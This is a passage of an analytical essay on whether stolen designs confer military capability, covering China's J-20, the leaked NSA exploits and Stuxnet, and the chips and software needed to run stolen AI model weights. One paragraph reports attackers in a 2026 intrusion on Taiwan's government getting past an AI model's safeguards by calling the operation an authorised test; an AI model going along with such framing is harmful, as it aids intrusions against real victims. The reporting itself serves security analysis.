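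China's case involves theft more directly. Between 2007 and 2011, hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs and blueprints of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999 and recruited former employees of Western aerospace organisations. Other help was legal or semi-official. Israel supplied know-how for an earlier generation of fighters, and Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and trained the Chinese workers.

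The result was the J-20, which China put into service in 2017. The Gillis judged it clearly inferior to the F-22. Radar and heat sensors could detect it more easily from the sides and rear, and also from the front because of the small extra wings near its nose. It flew with Russian engines or older Chinese ones, neither powerful enough for supercruise, which is sustained supersonic flight without the afterburner, a part that burns fuel quickly. China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine it was developing for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The Gillis had little direct evidence about the aircraft's sensors and computers, but they inferred weakness there because China reportedly had trouble with the flight-control software, which is easier to write than the software for those systems.

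They also estimated how much China had saved in money, citing a price of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They put the advantage at 14 to 20 percent, although their own figures give 16 to 30 percent. They found no saving in time, since each aircraft took about twenty years from the start of the project to service.

This last comparison may understate how much the stolen data helped. The American engineers who began the F-22 had already built the F-117, whereas China's experience of making fighters was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. That China started so far behind and still took no longer than the United States could be a sign that foreign knowledge helped a great deal. Nobody can observe how long China would have needed without that knowledge, and it cannot be inferred from the Gillis' two cases.

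### Objections to the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019), and the Gillis replied there. The Gillis also had a more public exchange with the American political scientist Robert Farley in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs.

Farley accepts that stealth is hard to copy but questions the *Dreadnought* as a comparison. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, he calls the ship an "architectural" innovation, meaning that it mainly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly. He suggests that a fairer modern comparison would be precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing parts and which China has mastered better than stealth. If he is right,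 stealth may be harder to copy than the *Dreadnought* because it is a different kind of innovation, rather than because weapons grew more complex over a century.

The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that they were explaining change over 150 years, during which differences in type matter little compared with the growth in complexity. They say the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on turbines, steel and fire-control equipment that were new or still in development. They also argue that if the *Dreadnought* was a rearrangement of existing technology, so was the F-22. The F-117 reflected about as much radar energy as a golf ball and the F-22 about as much as a marble, which they consider an improvement on existing stealth. The F-22's engines and sensors also descended from earlier American ones.

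That last reply counts against Farley's distinction, but it also suggests a different explanation. American companies were already familiar with the parts that went into the F-22, while Chinese companies were not. German industry, by contrast, already made excellent armour and guns before the *Dreadnought* appeared. How quickly a country can copy a weapon may depend less on the weapon's complexity than on how many of its parts the country can already make. The Gillis' notion of absorptive capacity allows for this, but their two cases do not show which of the two factors made the difference.

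Farley also questions how widely the argument applies, because many important weapons, including cruise and ballistic missiles and many drones, are simple enough for a wide range of industrial countries to build if they choose to. Mauro Gilli replies in the Gady interview that China has also bought aircraft carriers, fighters and attack submarines, so either it doubts that missiles alone are enough or it is wasting its money.

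Farley also suspects that the legal arms trade, in which sellers help buyers set up production, spreads technology better than hacking does. China's experience with the Su-27 partly supports this, since Russian instructors gave it a production line that no stolen file could have provided. But the instructors, though willing to teach, did not pass on everything. China broke the agreement in 2004 to build its own version, the J-11, and at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Su-27's.

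He also points out that China ranked second only to the United States in stealth. In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis reply that second place may be worth little when small flaws reveal an aircraft to another's sensors. They also stress how slowly stealth has spread. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, but thirty years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had a fighter to match the F-22.

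Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that no amount of determination replaces experience. He was answering what he says was the most common objection, that a determined enough state will find a way. He cited China's engines as an example. Chinese engineers had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and still could not find out why the most advanced one kept exploding.

### Chinese fighters by the end of 2026

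Justin Bronk's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building around 20 a year. By mid-2025 China had about 300 in service, and production had reportedly reached about 120 a year. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) reports independent estimates of roughly 500, about what Bronk's figures imply for late 2026. The United States built only 187 F-22s, although it also has several hundred F-35s.

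| | What the Gillis found in 2019 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | In service since 2017 but not fully operational | About 500 J-20s in service |
| Engines | Russian or older Chinese engines; the planned engine failing in tests | Chinese WS-10 engines as standard; use of the planned WS-15 unclear |
| Electronics | Probably well behind, judging by the flight-control software | Modern electronically steered radar on every fighter in production; little public evidence on how well the aircraft combines its data |
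| Stealth | Weaknesses at the front, sides and rear | Possible new coatings on some prototypes; no public measurements |

The engine is still the weakest part of the J-20 programme. In early December 2026 an improved version, the J-20A, flew at China's main air show for the first time. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the two aircraft there had WS-10 engines rather than the more powerful WS-15, which a prototype had reportedly flown with in 2023. The WS-15 may still have problems, or the Chinese air force may have decided that the latest WS-10 is good enough. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentator on Chinese state television who said that the domestic engines already allow sustained supersonic cruise. Outside analysts expect the WS-15 to provide that ability, so the claim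 needs better evidence than a statement on state television.

On this evidence, the Gillis correctly predicted that engines would take China a long time but overestimated how much that would hold it back. China solved the supply problem with a less capable engine that it could make in quantity, and designed the aircraft around it. It also made improvements that their comparison with the F-22 left out, including in missiles. RUSI reports that two Chinese air-to-air missiles in service have a longer range than their American and European equivalents. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots flying J-10s, an older and less stealthy Chinese fighter, used the export version of one of these missiles, the PL-15, to shoot down at least one of the Indian Air Force's French-built Rafales.

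In a war over the western Pacific, American fighters would depend on tanker aircraft and on bases within reach of Chinese missiles, so only part of the fleet could fight at any time. China could therefore make the sky more dangerous for its opponent even if the J-20 were inferior to the F-22 in a one-on-one fight. Bronk concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air "is no longer guaranteed in the Indo-Pacific". According to the summary of the Gillis' article, China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", but within seven years that forecast looked doubtful.

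Their narrower claim has held up better. They said only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the leaders' time and at a fraction of their cost, not that it would fail. China has needed about three decades of work on stealth fighters, and longer on engines, to get this far. The J-20 is also untested in combat. Balestrieri considers Chinese pilots less capable than American ones and notes that China last fought a war in 1979.

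### How much came from copying

*Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, credits most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology. It adds that the difficulty of copying advanced technology limits this strategy. The strategy includes licences, purchases and joint ventures as well as theft, so the finding does not show how much the stolen files contributed.

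China was also paying to build its own scientific base long before the hacking began. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014) traces the effort to four senior scientists who wrote to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, in the 1980s, warning that the country might fall permanently behind. The government responded with a research programme named 863, the first of many. By 2010, in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, Cheung described a "gradual but accelerating shift" towards original work and expected China eventually to join the top tier of military technology. That forecast has held up better than Gillis's, perhaps because it was based on the whole defence industry instead of one aircraft's faults.

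Stolen designs and domestic industry complemented each other, so their effects are hard to separate, but the stages of the J-20 programme give some idea of how much each contributed. The aircraft began with Russian engines and a shape that many observers thought resembled the F-22's. It later switched to Chinese engines, which had been in development for decades. Annual output rose about sixfold between 2020 and 2025, which required factories, suppliers and trained workers in China.

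China also needed foreign help to train its pilots. According to RUSI, Chinese aircrew used to follow rigid plans and rely heavily on controllers for direction, but their training has become much more realistic. One reason is that significant numbers of experienced former Western aircrew have gone to China to teach. China had to hire people to get this knowledge, much as earlier states had sent students to learn in foreign nuclear laboratories.

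China has less to copy for its newest aircraft. In 2025 it flew at least two next-generation prototypes, including a large tailless design with three engines that Western analysts call the J-36. Stolen data may have contributed to the J-36's materials or software, but no Western air force has a similar aircraft in service.

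## Cyber weapons: code that copies perfectly and soon stops working

Possessing a file is most likely to amount to military capability when the file is an exploit, because an exploit needs no factory and a thief may be able to use it the same day. Even so, few states carry out damaging cyber operations. The code can also stop working within weeks, unlike the plans for an atomic bomb.

### What an operation needs besides an exploit

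Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies military hacking, says a cyber force needs five things: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he puts people first, including lawyers, target analysts and strategists as well as hackers. Tools are the programs that operators use once they are inside a network, including the payload, which copies or destroys data. Infrastructure includes the servers through which operators send commands and collect stolen files.

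Smeets considers exploits perhaps the least important of the five. He says most military operations use known flaws that the victim has not fixed. Much public discussion instead concerns "zero-days", exploits for flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit may also give the operators only initial access. They may still need to gain administrator rights, and they have to move through the network undetected and choose a payload that works there. They can fail at any of these steps. Smeets quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who said that success depends above all on knowing the target's network better than its owners do. Attackers who know it that well can often get in with something simpler than a zero-day.

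To cause physical damage, such as by disrupting a power grid or a dam, a team also needs people who understand the machinery and the particular devices on the site. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached its billing system but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could no longer bill customers and partly to keep the malware from spreading.

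The difficulty also depends on how exact the result has to be. Smeets compares two thieves who both want a handbag from a car. One can walk down a dark street with a hammer until he finds a suitable car, while the other must take the bag from a particular car as it drives past at 2 p.m. Anyone who has taken a single hacking course could manage the digital equivalent of the first theft, he says, but armed forces usually need to hit a specific target at a specific time.

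### The NSA's tools in other hands

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it said came from the Equation Group, a very skilled team of spies that researchers link to the NSA. It offered the rest to the highest bidder. According to *Buckeye*, an analysis by the American security company Symantec, the last large release, in April 2017, contained several exploits, a program for managing them, and DoublePulsar, a "backdoor" that lets an attacker load more code onto a computer. The best-known exploit was EternalBlue, which worked against Microsoft Windows. Computerworld dates the release to 14 April, counts 12 Windows exploits in it, and reports that the Shadow Brokers are believed to have ties to Russia.

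Most of these exploits were already becoming obsolete. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* cites a Washington Post report that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the exploits were released. One of the other exploits relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, and three did not work on any version of the software that Microsoft still supported, according to Wccftech's *The NSA Effect*.

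The release comes close to a natural experiment in weapon theft. Everyone received the same files on the same day, so differences in how people used them reflect their aims and what they could add. Two state groups used the published tools in well-known attacks. A third state group had already obtained some of the tools by another route.

| User | Attack | What the copied tools supplied | What the user added | Outcome |
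|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean state hackers | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | A way into Windows computers without the March patch, and from one to the next | Ransom software and a way to collect payment | Disruption worldwide, very little money |
| Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit | NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | The same | Entry through Ukrainian accounting software; a data-wiping payload disguised as ransom software | Damage worldwide, including in Russia |
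| Buckeye, a group linked to China | Spying from March 2016 | A version of the DoublePulsar backdoor | Its own delivery tool and a further zero-day | Lasting access to selected organisations |

The new holders could use the leaked tools almost at once. Attackers infected more than 200,000 systems with them within two weeks, according to the encyclopedia article *The Shadow Brokers*. WannaCry followed 28 days after the release and NotPetya 74 days after it. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years to build and test a bomb from a stolen design.

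Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and from NotPetya at billions of dollars each. Wired reported in 2018 that the White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. According to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report*, WannaCry affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances. The health service recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments, but the true figure may be about 19,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that the harm would have been greater if a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more computers.

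The two groups had to supply the rest themselves, and neither did it very well. Smeets blames WannaCry's tiny earnings on technical problems and poor development by the North Koreans. NotPetya could not unlock its victims' files, so it could only destroy. It entered through an accounting firm in Ukraine, spread around the world and hit Russian organisations too. Smeets thinks the Russian unit must have known it would spread well beyond Ukraine, but he doubts the unit expected consequences on this scale.

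Both groups therefore gained the NSA's reach but not its control. The stolen files supplied most of what an attacker needs to cause disruption without caring where it happens. They supplied much less of what a military needs to disable one enemy system at a chosen time and leave everything else running. The case probably makes theft look more useful than it usually is, because nobody has counted the people who downloaded the same files and achieved nothing.

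Buckeye is the exception because it used its copy carefully. Symantec does not know how the group obtained the tools, but its preferred explanation is that Buckeye rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA gave away part of its weapon by using it. The exploit also required information about the target computer's memory layout, and Buckeye found a previously unknown flaw that revealed it. The group later extended its delivery tool from 32-bit to 64-bit computers and newer versions of Windows. It had been breaking into organisations since at least 2009, so it already had the people and habits that the files could not provide. It resembles the "almost there" country that Gilli and Gilli describe as best placed to benefit from espionage.

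### Stuxnet, built for one target

Stuxnet spread even more freely than the NSA's tools, but it was almost useless to anyone who found a copy. The United States and Israel allegedly built it to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and it became public in 2010. One version interfered with valves and another with rotor speed. It destroyed machines in an apparently random pattern, and many Iranian scientists thought the failures were their own mistakes. Iran dismissed some of them for incompetence.

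Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and infected computers around the world, including in the United States. The owners of those computers had to pay to clean them up, but the destructive part of the program never started because it ran only when it detected a particular arrangement of centrifuges turning at a particular speed. A foreign government could copy the file from any infected computer, but it would have had to replace the destructive part to use the program against another factory.

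According to Smeets, that part required the attackers to map the equipment at Natanz and rebuild it, using centrifuges that had belonged to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, so that they could test the code repeatedly. Nuclear scientists had to check that the replica was accurate.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber attack slightly increases the power of states that are already strong, because turning code into a weapon with a precise physical effect is so complicated. Organisations that can collect the intelligence, build the test plant and manage the uncertainty are much rarer than people who can write an exploit. Many commentators had instead seen Stuxnet as proof that the internet gives weak actors a cheap way to hurt strong ones. The description of a later talk by Lindsay at the Hertie School in Berlin presents the operation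 as part of about two decades of covert campaigns. Chris Morton's book chapter on Stuxnet also links it to the spying programs Duqu and Flame, which shared features with it.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, compares the costs of cyber attack and defence in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argues that the balance exists only between particular opponents, and rejects the common claim that cyberspace as a whole favours attackers. Each side's costs depend mainly on how skilfully its organisation creates and manages complicated technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers have simpler goals. Attackers who want to cause precise physical damage lose the advantage of a simpler goal, and Slayton calculates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

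A stolen exploit saves the cost of writing it, which according to Slayton is seldom the main expense. But high costs do not necessarily deter a government. Slayton estimates that each side valued the stakes in Stuxnet at about a hundred times what it spent.

Stuxnet did spread knowledge of what is possible, as the first atomic bomb had. Before 2010 most politicians did not know that code could wreck machinery. But in this case the knowledge also helped defenders. Smeets points out that if centrifuges started failing in Iran today, the staff would immediately suspect an attack. He compares a hacker to a magician, whose stolen trick impresses an audience less if they have already seen it.

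### Why cyber commands stay small

In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets writes that many governments set up military cyber commands from about 2010 with official permission to attack, yet relatively few of them have carried out attacks. The reasons are partly legal. In countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, a command needs a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, so its staff get little real practice and the good ones have reasons to leave. Smeets says the Dutch command has never deployed on its own.

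Training only partly makes up for this. Some armed forces believed that a six-week course would be enough, while others concluded that operators need at least a year. Many of the best hackers taught themselves for fun as teenagers, and nobody has worked out how to turn that into a curriculum. Units can practise on a cyber range, which is an imitation of a real network, but several European countries have spent only a few million on theirs, while the US Army's cost about a billion. Skills also fade without use, as they do for bomb designers during a halt to testing, so a unit that once carried out a difficult operation may not be able to repeat it ten years later.

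Russia's Sandworm has had the practice these commands lack. It has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power grid and improved its methods as it went, though its attempt to cut power after the full-scale invasion of 2022 failed.

Inactive states may still be capable of cyber attacks, and Smeets accepts that some hold back by choice. After Stuxnet, for example, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to damage critical infrastructure across Iran if nuclear talks collapsed, but never used it. Smeets has no access to secret records, and people who do disagree about how well cyber operations work. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, thought those against Islamic State were often ineffective, while some generals rated them highly. Public evidence shows that targeted attacks are hard to carry out, but not how many determined states could manage one.

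### How an exploit loses its value

Smeets argues in *A matter of time* that cyber weapons age faster than other weapons and in a different way. When he wrote, the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old and still worked. An exploit works only as long as the software flaw it uses remains. A programmer introduces the flaw by mistake. Later somebody discovers it, the software's maker learns of it and issues a patch, and each user either installs the patch or doesn't. How long the weapon lasts depends on the type of flaw, the means of access, the payload, and the skill of both attacker and defender.

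He concludes that this short life benefits great powers and that cyber programmes need to be funded differently from conventional ones. A state with a permanent team can keep replacing the weapons it loses, but a thief has a stock of unknown age and cannot renew it. Specialists disagree about whether holders are more likely to attack because their weapons will expire. Martin Libicki thinks expiry encourages patience, since surprise is best saved for when it matters most. Andrew Krepinevich thinks it creates pressure to use a weapon before it expires.

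The original owner can also make every copy of a stolen exploit less useful by telling the software's maker about the flaw, a remedy that the owner of a stolen missile lacks. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* makes this point against commentators who likened the NSA leak to stolen missiles. The NSA used this remedy in early 2017, though doing so spoiled its own weapon. Nobody can do the same to a copied AI model, whose advantage fades only as better models appear.

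But a patch also shows attentive readers where the flaw was. In a timeline of the leak for Indiana University, Gianpaolo Russo notes that Microsoft's March patch amounted to full disclosure before the Shadow Brokers had published any of the code. From then on, the danger to each computer depended on how quickly its owner installed the patch.

### Old exploits on neglected computers

Many owners are slow to update their systems. Every health organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. The British government had told hospital trusts in 2014 to prepare to move off Windows XP by April 2015, and the health service's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April 2017, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, and NotPetya struck 105 days after.

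Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, dispute some analysts' claim that a cyber weapon works only once. They argue that the victim needs time to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a repair. Buckeye's delivery tool relied partly on a flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, but Symantec saw attackers still using the tool in September 2018.

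Suppose that an exploit works on 100 million computers when its maker issues a patch, and that 99 percent of owners install it, leaving one million computers vulnerable. The exploit is still excellent for a criminal looking for any victim, but it has probably been useless since the first week to a government that wants to enter one well-run ministry. Smeets's argument and the reply to it are each right about the kind of attacker they consider. Smeets also remarks that most military operations use known flaws, so even armed forces often find unpatched targets.

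A thief may therefore be able to use an old exploit for years, but only against opponents that have not updated their software. It cannot rely on the exploit in a crisis, because it does not control who updates.

### Exploits for sale and AI attackers in 2025 and 2026

People still steal and sell exploits. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight components of secret hacking tools over three years. The contracts, according to the US Department of Justice, provided for further payments in return for continuing support, which suggests that even a professional buyer expected to need more than the files.

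AI has changed who can supply such support. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, predicted in 2025 that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

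By late November the UK's cyber agency had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, agency staff Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) describe attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI models plan and carry out an intrusion. Security companies wrote these programs to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's findings that the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, because open models are cheap and illegal resellers offer access to closed ones. But the agency found that attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

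An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows what such a combination can do. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, cites the Israeli company Dream, which found that the attackers built their tool from two open-source frameworks. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test. The software they downloaded gave them much of the skill that Smeets says a force must recruit, although they used it to steal data, not to carry out precisely timed sabotage.

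A review of misuse of Anthropic's models, summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, found that attackers of modest ability were working at the technical level of much stronger ones. If that is right, attackers now need less skill of their own for the ordinary stages of an intrusion, which weakens Slayton's argument about cost more than Lindsay's about Stuxnet. No public case yet shows AI replacing the intelligence gathering and the test plant that Stuxnet needed.

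The NCSC's word "familiar" may not stay reassuring. On 1 December 2026 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had planted no flaw in it.

### Whether AI shortens an exploit's life

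AI shortens the time a flaw stays secret. When software makers can search their own code with AI, they are more likely to find and fix a zero-day that a government has kept for years. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. A stolen stock of zero-days should therefore stop working sooner than the NSA's did.

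Once a patch is released, AI does not ensure that it gets installed on a neglected hospital computer, and a thousand patches a month are harder to test and install than ten. Meanwhile, an attacker's agents can check huge numbers of systems for old flaws at little cost, so attackers may now find more victims in a week with a public, years-old exploit than they used to. For now, AI seems to shorten the useful life of exploits against opponents who update quickly and to make them more profitable against everyone else. Automatic defence could reduce the number who update slowly, but the NCSC's David Chismon thinks such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. In December the agency advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.

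## Running a copied AI model: files, chips and scale

Stolen weights, unlike a stolen exploit, keep working whatever their original owner does. But running them requires software and suitable chips, and how much work the model can do depends on how many chips the holder has.

### What the file needs around it

Kimi K3 is useful for studying what it takes to run a copied model, because Moonshot published much of the supporting software along with the weights. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, with most of the weights stored at four bits each. At 16 bits, a common choice during training, the weights would fill about 5.56 terabytes, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on how Moonshot trained the model.

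The holder also needs the architecture, which specifies the model's layers, how they connect and what calculation each one performs. It is so much smaller than the weights that, as RAND points out, an engineer can memorize it, and many employees have to know it to do their jobs. A thief who can get the weights can therefore probably get the architecture too.

Inference software turns the architecture into instructions for the chips. Good programs such as vLLM and SGLang are free, but they may not yet support every part of a new model. Most of K3's layers, for example, condense the earlier text into a summary of fixed size instead of storing data on every word. vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program stores and reuses such summaries. Moonshot had published fast code for these layers, an outside programmer improved it for an older type of chip, and the vLLM team tested and adopted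 the improvements within a day. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret cannot ask strangers for this kind of help.

AI may reduce the need for it. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that K3 spent 24 hours optimising four pieces of low-level chip code without human help, cutting the running time of two of them by 55 and 74 percent. Someone who had stolen a closed model could use a published model for the same kind of work.

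The software that runs K3 must also follow the model's format. It has to use special markers to separate the user's words from instructions, tool descriptions and tool results in the input, and it has to separate the reasoning, answers and tool requests in the output. In a long conversation, it must send the model's earlier reasoning back along with its answers. These rules are easy to follow once written down, but a thief without them might get poor results and not know why.

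The software then spreads the weights across the fast memory attached to the chips. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in fast memory for the model to respond quickly.

The ease of installation depends partly on the chips. Soon after K3's release, a user described running it on 16 Nvidia H200 chips in a post on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most of the official instructions assumed a newer type of chip. The user first tried vLLM, a public tool for running models, but it took up 130 gigabytes on each chip instead of the expected 98, and doubling the number of chips barely helped. Another tool, SGLang, worked after two small changes to the settings. The model was ready 13 minutes after a cold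 start, with 11 of those minutes spent loading the weights. So a skilled user could run the model with public tools, although this user also had instructions written for it.

A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, the holder needs another program that recognises when the text is a request to run a command, search a database or use some other tool. The program carries out the request, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. Much of this software is public too. Moonshot released AgentEnv, which lets agents work in isolated computers that operators can quickly copy or reset. But the holder still has to connect the agent to the holder's own databases and networks.

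| Component | Published model, such as Kimi K3 | Stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free download | The stolen file |
| Architecture | Published | Stolen with the weights, or partly inferred from them |
| Inference software | Public programs that already support the model | Public programs, plus model-specific code that the thief must steal or write |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Published | Small enough to steal easily; otherwise trial and error |
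| Agent tools | Partly public | Public tools, or the owner's if stolen |
| Chips, electricity and operators | The holder must supply them | The holder must supply them |
| Tuning to the users' actual requests | The holder must do it | The holder must do it |

Tuning takes time because it depends on what people ask. When many requests begin with the same text, such as the same computer code, a service can process that text once and reuse the result. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* cites Moonshot's figure of more than 90 percent reuse for programming work on Moonshot's own system, but warns against expecting the same rate from a new installation.

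### An illustration in round numbers

Suppose a thief copies a model with one trillion parameters, a realistic size, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Eight H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model fits, but it leaves only 16 gigabytes free on each chip for the software's working data and the stored data for each conversation in progress, which grows as the conversation gets longer. In practice, that is too little. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, for an earlier model of this size and precision, gives 16 chips as the smallest workable unit for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens.

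To estimate how fast the copy can work, suppose it is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token. Each of those parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about 10¹¹ operations. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is well below the advertised peak of the best chips, it can produce at most 3,000 tokens a second.

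Suppose the holder wants to run 10,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, or 500,000 tokens a second in total. If each chip produces 3,000 tokens a second, the holder needs at least 167 chips.

### Why real use needs more chips

The figure of 167 chips assumes they are always calculating, but they often wait for data. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the relevant weights from its memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose each chip reads 5 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of an H200. Eight chips working on a single conversation could fetch the 50 gigabytes of weights needed for each token about 800 times a second. They could do the arithmetic for 24,000 tokens a second, so they would be idle about 97 percent of the time.

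Operators reduce the waste by serving many conversations together, so that the chips fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. But different conversations use different experts, so a busy group of eight chips has to read nearly the whole terabyte at every step. It can do this only 40 times a second, so no agent would reach the target of 50 tokens a second, however few operations its tokens required.

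Operators can spread each copy over more chips to make it faster, but the chips then spend more time exchanging results. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. According to vLLM, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's newer chips. Outside developers had trained the small model specially for K3, so someone with a stolen model would have to steal or train an equivalent.

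Agents also read far more than they write, because they work through documents, code and the results of their own commands. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If an agent reads ten tokens for every token it writes, the minimum rises to about 1,800 chips. If the service can reuse saved work for nine of those ten, as may be possible for programming, judging by Moonshot's figure, the minimum falls back to about 330. But the saved work takes up memory. In the H200 installation, each chip had memory left for about 309,000 tokens, while a single K3 conversation can run to a million.

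A real installation can fall far short of these estimates. The H200 user's 16 chips produced 16.8 tokens a second with one request at a time. With 54 requests at once they produced 147 in total, or fewer than three for each request. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, roughly twice as many as the invented model, so the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 23,000 tokens a second, and the installation reached less than 1 percent of that.

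| Assumption | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Writing only, with the chips always busy | 167 |
| Ten tokens read for each one written, nine of them from saved work | About 330 |
| Ten tokens read for each one written, no saved work | About 1,800 |
| The total rate measured for K3 on H200 chips | About 54,000 |

Nobody would build a large service at the rate in the last row. The total was still rising when the test ended, and H200 chips, unlike newer ones, have to convert K3's 4-bit numbers before using them. But the range shows that two holders with the same weights and number of chips can get very different amounts of work from them. The thief's engineers have to close most of that gap themselves, and good engineers may save as many chips as a successful smuggling operation would supply.

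### One copy is cheap, and the owner's scale is not

In November 2026 the cloud company Spheron was renting out eight Nvidia B300 chips, enough to run one copy of K3, for about $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. A criminal group could afford that, and it would be a negligible expense for an army. A holder who cannot risk renting has to buy chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for a production service, according to the hosting company Northflank. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that 64 chips cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. The power figure works out to 700 watts a chip, so it probably excludes cooling and other equipment.

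These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of model weights, calls the computing needed to run a stolen model "negligible" in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

He is right about one copy, but the cost grows with use. The 10,000 agents in the illustration would write about 43 billion tokens a day. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost about $216,000 a day, or $79 million a year, almost exactly the reported cost of training GPT-4. Running costs have fallen since then, but someone operating a stolen model on a larger scale could still spend more on running it than its owner spent on training it.

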